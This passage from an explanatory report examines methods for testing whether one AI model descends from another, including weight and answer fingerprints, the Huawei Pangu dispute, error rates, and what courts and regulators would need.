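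Getting all developers to register their models is the harder problem. Companies with legal duties might do so, but students and hobbyists probably would not, so the record of which models derive from which would have the same gaps as it does now. The EU AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but not of general-purpose models.

### What the law requires

No law in force in the EU, including the AI Act, appears to require a signature or a bill of materials for a model. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to inform companies that build on them, but the law firm Freshfields notes that open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. Most people who upload derivatives use far too little compute to pass the European Commission's one-third threshold, so they are unlikely to have to provide even a summary of their training data.

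From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up a bill of materials for software products. The bill must cover at least the main components, but it is unclear whether a model's weights count as one.

California's law on training data, Assembly Bill 2013, applies to smaller modifications. Since January 2026 it has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians, even for free. It explicitly covers fine-tuning that materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. The start-up in Denver might therefore have to describe its clinic records, but the law does not require it to name the base model.

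## Testing whether one model descends from another

The vets' software company in the last example has the Denver model's weights, so it could still try to identify the parent. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so they can serve as a fingerprint of the parent.

A tester must decide whether a suspect model's weights came from one of one or more candidate parents. Some tests compare the weights directly, while others need only the models' answers or the probabilities they give to possible answers. *Stemma* (2026), an answer-based test, assumes that the tester has full access to the candidate parent but can only send text to the suspect and read its replies, as when a developer suspects a competitor's online service.

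In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) count two models as related if they began training from the same random numbers. They trained four small models from two random starts and two datasets, and only models with the same start matched. A match therefore doesn't prove copying, because two developers who used the same software and random seed could produce matching models independently, though this is unlikely for large models with different designs.

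### Comparing patterns across layers

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, proposed one of the simplest tests of weights. In each layer of a language model, a mechanism called attention relates the tokens to one another, using four tables of weights known as query, key, value and output. The test has four steps:

1. Take one kind of table and calculate the standard deviation of its weights in each layer. This gives a list, σ₁ to σ_L, where L is the number of layers.
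2. Normalise the list, so that only its pattern remains: zₗ = (σₗ − mean of the list) / standard deviation of the list.
3. Do the same for the other model, whose values are z′ₗ, and calculate the correlation: r = (z₁z′₁ + z₂z′₂ + … + z_L z′_L) / L.
4. Repeat for the other three kinds of table.

A model whose weights have standard deviations of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07 in three layers has the normalised pattern −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. Doubling every weight would leave that pattern unchanged. If one model has more layers than the other, the tester stretches the shorter list by interpolation. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns have the same shape, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

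Yoon and colleagues checked the method on models with known parents, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made from an ordinary one. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The parent's pattern survived this conversion, which developers call upcycling. Zhang and Goldstein found that, on a public benchmark, the method detected 99.2% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated ones.

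### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. The paper accused Huawei of upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training a model from scratch. The correlations between the two models were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

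The accusers were hard to identify. The paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The GitHub post also cited a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). It acknowledged referring to other developers' open-source code (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Huawei said it had properly licensed and marked all such components, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The Decoder also reports that the analysis had disappeared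 from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

The copyright notice fits Huawei's account as well as the accusers', because a company can reuse another's code without its weights. The correlation is stronger evidence, but correlations between pairs of models in Alibaba's Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so similar design and training might explain part of a high score. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a few dozen layers provide much less evidence than the same number of independent measurements would. Yoon and colleagues needed a control group of unrelated models with designs and training close to Pangu's, but had none.

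They also claimed more than weights can show, writing of "potential fabrication in technical reporting" and suggesting that the model's main contributors probably knew of the misconduct. Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Huawei could lawfully have built on it if it kept the required notices. The more serious charge was that Huawei had misdescribed where its model came from.

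The result justified an investigation but did not prove the accusation. Zhang and Goldstein later listed Pangu among "models of unclear origin", and no court or neutral expert appears to have settled the matter. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could repeat the analysis during the dispute, although both models' weights were public.

### A test that prefers to abstain

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so they designed their tool, modelDNA, to be cautious. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a suspect's weights, compares them with 37 base models in up to four ways, and estimates the probability of descent. At 90% or more it reports a match. Between 50% and 90% it reports only that the evidence is suggestive. If it can't make one of the comparisons, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so that missing evidence doesn't count as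 a similarity. A match means only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" the parent.

The paper tested modelDNA on models whose publishers had documented the parents. The tool identified the right parent among eight candidates for all 13 models that counted towards the score, and reported no matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.66, which falls in the "suggestive" range, although the paper describes that range as empty. A tool that treated any score above 0.5 as a match would have wrongly matched at least one unrelated pair.

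This caution means modelDNA can miss real descendants. The developers of SOLAR-10.7B built it by stacking layers from Mistral 7B, which raised the number of layers from 32 to 48. modelDNA can't compare models with different numbers of layers, so it reported no match. A developer accused of copying could misuse such a result as proof of innocence. Zhang and Goldstein's method correctly identified SOLAR's layers as Mistral's first 24 followed by its last 24.

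modelDNA also mistook a light fine-tune of Llama 2 for a quantized copy. It named the right parent, but an investigator who believed the label might not look for the person whose training had introduced a flaw.

For merged models, the tool can estimate how much each parent contributed. Since merging is close to a weighted sum, the merged model's weights, y, should satisfy

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃,

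where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the parents' weights and the shares α add up to 1. The author of a model called Monarch-7B had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%. modelDNA estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, but still classified the result as ambiguous because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The estimate also depends on the list of candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, the tool assigned a 44% share to one of its grandparents.

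### Removing what unrelated models share

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, tried to reduce false matches by removing a feature that most trained models have in common. Part of each layer uses one table of weights to take information in and another to send it out. Multiplying the two gives a square table, M. Training tends to give M a large component along the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Thakur and Khoury subtract that component:

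R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I,

where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal, d is its number of rows and I is the identity matrix. They then compare only the remainders, R. On small language models, this reduced the similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

In 52 pairs of very small networks and 45 pairs of small language models, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. The researchers also compared Llama 2 with public models of the same design. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995, and CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models scored at most 0.0004.

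The formal statistical guarantee is weaker than this gap suggests. Thakur and Khoury call a pair related if it scores higher than every unrelated model in the comparison. With n unrelated models, the method can guarantee only a p-value of 1/(n + 1). With seven, that is 12.5%, well above the conventional 5% threshold. CodeLlama's score is still convincing because it is more than 800 times the highest unrelated score, but an opposing lawyer would bring up the 12.5%.

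Lineage tests often get perfect results on small test sets. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports perfect separation on 29 pairs, and an older method did equally well on them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) identified every related pair among 210, but all the pairs came from the same 21 models. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing approaches can fail in many lineage comparisons.

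### Why tests of weights miss distilled students

Thakur and Khoury also tested distilled students that started from random weights. These scored 0.002 on average, compared with 0.003 for unrelated models and 0.98 for fine-tuned ones.

Zhang and Goldstein's theory helps to explain the difference. Many arrangements of the same weights produce identical behaviour. For example, a developer could swap two units inside a network, along with all their connections, without changing any answer. Training adjusts weights to improve the answers, so it has no reason to prefer one such arrangement. If α describes the arrangement, then in the ideal case

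∂(error)/∂α = 0,

and α keeps the value that it had at the random start. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's arrangement. A distilled student learns from answers, which are the same under every arrangement, so it keeps its own.

DeepSeek's small Qwen-based models started from Qwen's weights, so a test of weights would detect their descent from Qwen but not from R1. Tests of weights therefore can't settle the American accusations of distillation, even if Anthropic and OpenAI let a neutral expert examine their models.

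### Working from answers alone

Comparing two models' answers may reveal a teacher's influence, but the result is harder to interpret. The models may also agree because they share weights or were trained on similar data. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions.

A rare ability shared by two models can be better evidence that one descends from the other. In 2024 developers noticed that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese inscriptions on oracle bones, an unusual skill it shared with another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, investigators showed that Llama3-V was substantially a copy of the MiniCPM model.

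Few models have such a distinctive skill, so most tests rely on large numbers of ordinary prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the next tokens that two models predict, then checks whether they agree more often than the suspect does with unrelated control models. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, extended this idea to many candidates at once:

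1. Give the suspect and every candidate the same 100,000 unfinished sentences, and record the next token from each.
2. Calculate how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's, on average.
3. Find the closest candidate, and measure how much closer it is than the average candidate, allowing for random variation.
4. Shuffle the distances among the candidates separately for each sentence, and repeat this 1,000 times. The shuffled results show how close the closest candidate would be by luck.
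5. If no more than 5% of the shuffles produce a result as extreme as the real one, put that candidate in the set of likely ancestors and remove it from the pool. Repeat until no remaining candidate stands out.

They collected 455 models from Hugging Face, each with up to three billion weights. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two real ancestors, the set of models identified as ancestors included both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

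The 95% guarantee limits how often the method misses a real ancestor, but not how often it includes an unrelated model. The shuffling tests whether all the candidates are equally close to the suspect. Even if none is an ancestor, one could stand out because its developer used similar data. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that larger pools are more likely to contain models that resemble the true source.

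*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses about 300 prompts designed so that the base model only just prefers one token to another. A derivative tends to keep these slight preferences, while an unrelated model usually doesn't. On about 700 variants of five base models, the test found between 81% and 98% of the descendants from answers alone, and wrongly matched at most 1.5% of unrelated models. Some older tests based on answers had false positive rates above 50%. The new test mostly missed descendants whose general abilities had deteriorated badly.

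### Ten false matches in a thousand

Suppose an investigator compares a model with 1,000 candidate parents, of which one is real. The test has a false positive rate of 1%, so the expected number of false matches is

999 × 0.01 ≈ 10.

If the test also finds the real parent, the investigator has about eleven matches, and each has only a 9% chance of being right. A journalist who published the first match would probably accuse the wrong company.

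The same test is far more informative when other evidence has already narrowed the search. Suppose a file name left in a product gives an investigator a 50% suspicion of one particular base model, as the internal name of Cursor's model might have done. If the test detects 99% of real parents, a match raises that suspicion to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01) = 99%.

Searching 1,000 candidates without any such evidence would require a much lower false positive rate. At a rate of one in 100,000, the search would produce a false match about once in 100 investigations. But researchers would need about 300,000 independent comparisons of unrelated models, without a false match, to show with 95% confidence that a test is that accurate. modelDNA's 107 comparisons are compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2.8%, and the true uncertainty is greater because many of the comparisons involve the same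 models.

Qiu and colleagues observed this problem in practice. With 50 candidates, an older method called REEF falsely flagged so many models that its score on one measure of accuracy fell to about 0.1. Their method, which judges all the candidates together, scored above 0.97 on the same measure.

### Reconstructing a family tree

Most similarity scores are the same in both directions, so they can show that two models are related but not which came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* infers the direction from what each model has learned. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the answers in its training data, and models later fine-tuned from it usually keep much of that increase.

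The tester needs each model's probabilities for chosen answers, but not its weights. For every task, the tester calculates how much better model m fits the examples than model f does. The score for f as the parent of m is

s = largest improvement − max(second-largest improvement, size of the largest decline).

A true parent should produce one large improvement and little other change. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics, which improves its fit by 0.8, then fine-tunes the result on translation, which adds 0.5 for that task. The candidates for the final model's parent score as follows:

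- The mathematics model scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, since only translation has improved.
- The base model scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, since both tasks have improved.

The mathematics model correctly comes out as the better candidate. If the tester instead treats the translation model as the mathematics model's parent, the score is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. An algorithm then selects the tree with the highest total score.

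The researchers built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. The method identified the right parent 74.0% of the time when given examples from the actual training data. Accuracy fell to 55.8% with similar examples that the developers had not used for training. In the trees based on Llama-3.1-8B, it was 23.3%, worse than the 33.3% that a tester would get by naming the base model as every model's parent.

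An outside investigator will rarely have the original training data, so the lower figures are more realistic. The main experiments also assume that the tester knows the original base model and every task, that no generation is missing, and that nobody merged any models. With the Denver model, the vets' software company might identify Fjord-8B as a distant ancestor but not be able to tell whether the student in Porto or the start-up in Denver had introduced the wrong doses.

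The tests also differ in the changes they tolerate:

| Test | What the tester needs | Changes it has survived | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Weights | Fine-tuning, upcycling | Less reliable below one billion weights |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | Fine-tuning, long further training, some quantization | Can't match models with different numbers of layers |
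| Thakur and Khoury | Weights | Fine-tuning, merged LoRA adapters, quantization, removal of many weights | Both models must have the same depth and width |
| Qiu and colleagues | Answers | Up to two generations of derivation | Tested on models of up to three billion weights |
| *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* | Probabilities of chosen answers | Up to three rounds of fine-tuning | Often names the wrong parent without the training data |

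These results mostly concern ordinary changes to a model. *Stemma* explicitly assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test. Some of the other tests resist certain kinds of disguise, but none can rule out a determined and well-resourced attempt. A negative result is therefore least reliable when the developer has a strong reason to hide the model's origin.

### What a court or regulator would need

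Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), American federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence have considered, among other things, the method's known or potential error rate. For a lineage test, a rate measured on models in general is not enough. A judge in a case like Pangu's would need to know how often the test wrongly matches independently trained models of similar size, design and training data. The expert should also:

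- name the candidates and fix the threshold before running the test
- report how many other models they compared, including those that didn't match
- preserve the exact files and code so that the other side can repeat the test
- confirm the match with a second method that uses different evidence.

The accused developer's training logs and earliest saved versions of the model may be better evidence than any fingerprint. A model trained from scratch begins with random weights and performs very badly at first, while one built on Qwen would start with most of Qwen's abilities. Huawei could have let a neutral expert examine these records for Pangu under a confidentiality agreement. If an AI agent ran the training, its operator would need to have kept the same records.

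Qiu and colleagues offer defendants a "non-infringement score", the p-value from the first round of their test. It averaged above 0.85 for models that were not derivatives and was close to zero for derivatives. A high p-value means only that the test did not find an ancestor among the candidate models. It does not rule out an ancestor outside that group, and courts should not treat it as the probability that the defendant is innocent.

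Thakur and Khoury stress that their score is "not a legal determination". Even a reliable match doesn't show whether the developer had permission, how much compute it added or who introduced a particular flaw. An injured person can use a match to identify which base model to compare with the derivative, and a regulator could use it to justify a request for training records. A fine or an award of damages should depend on what those records and further tests show.
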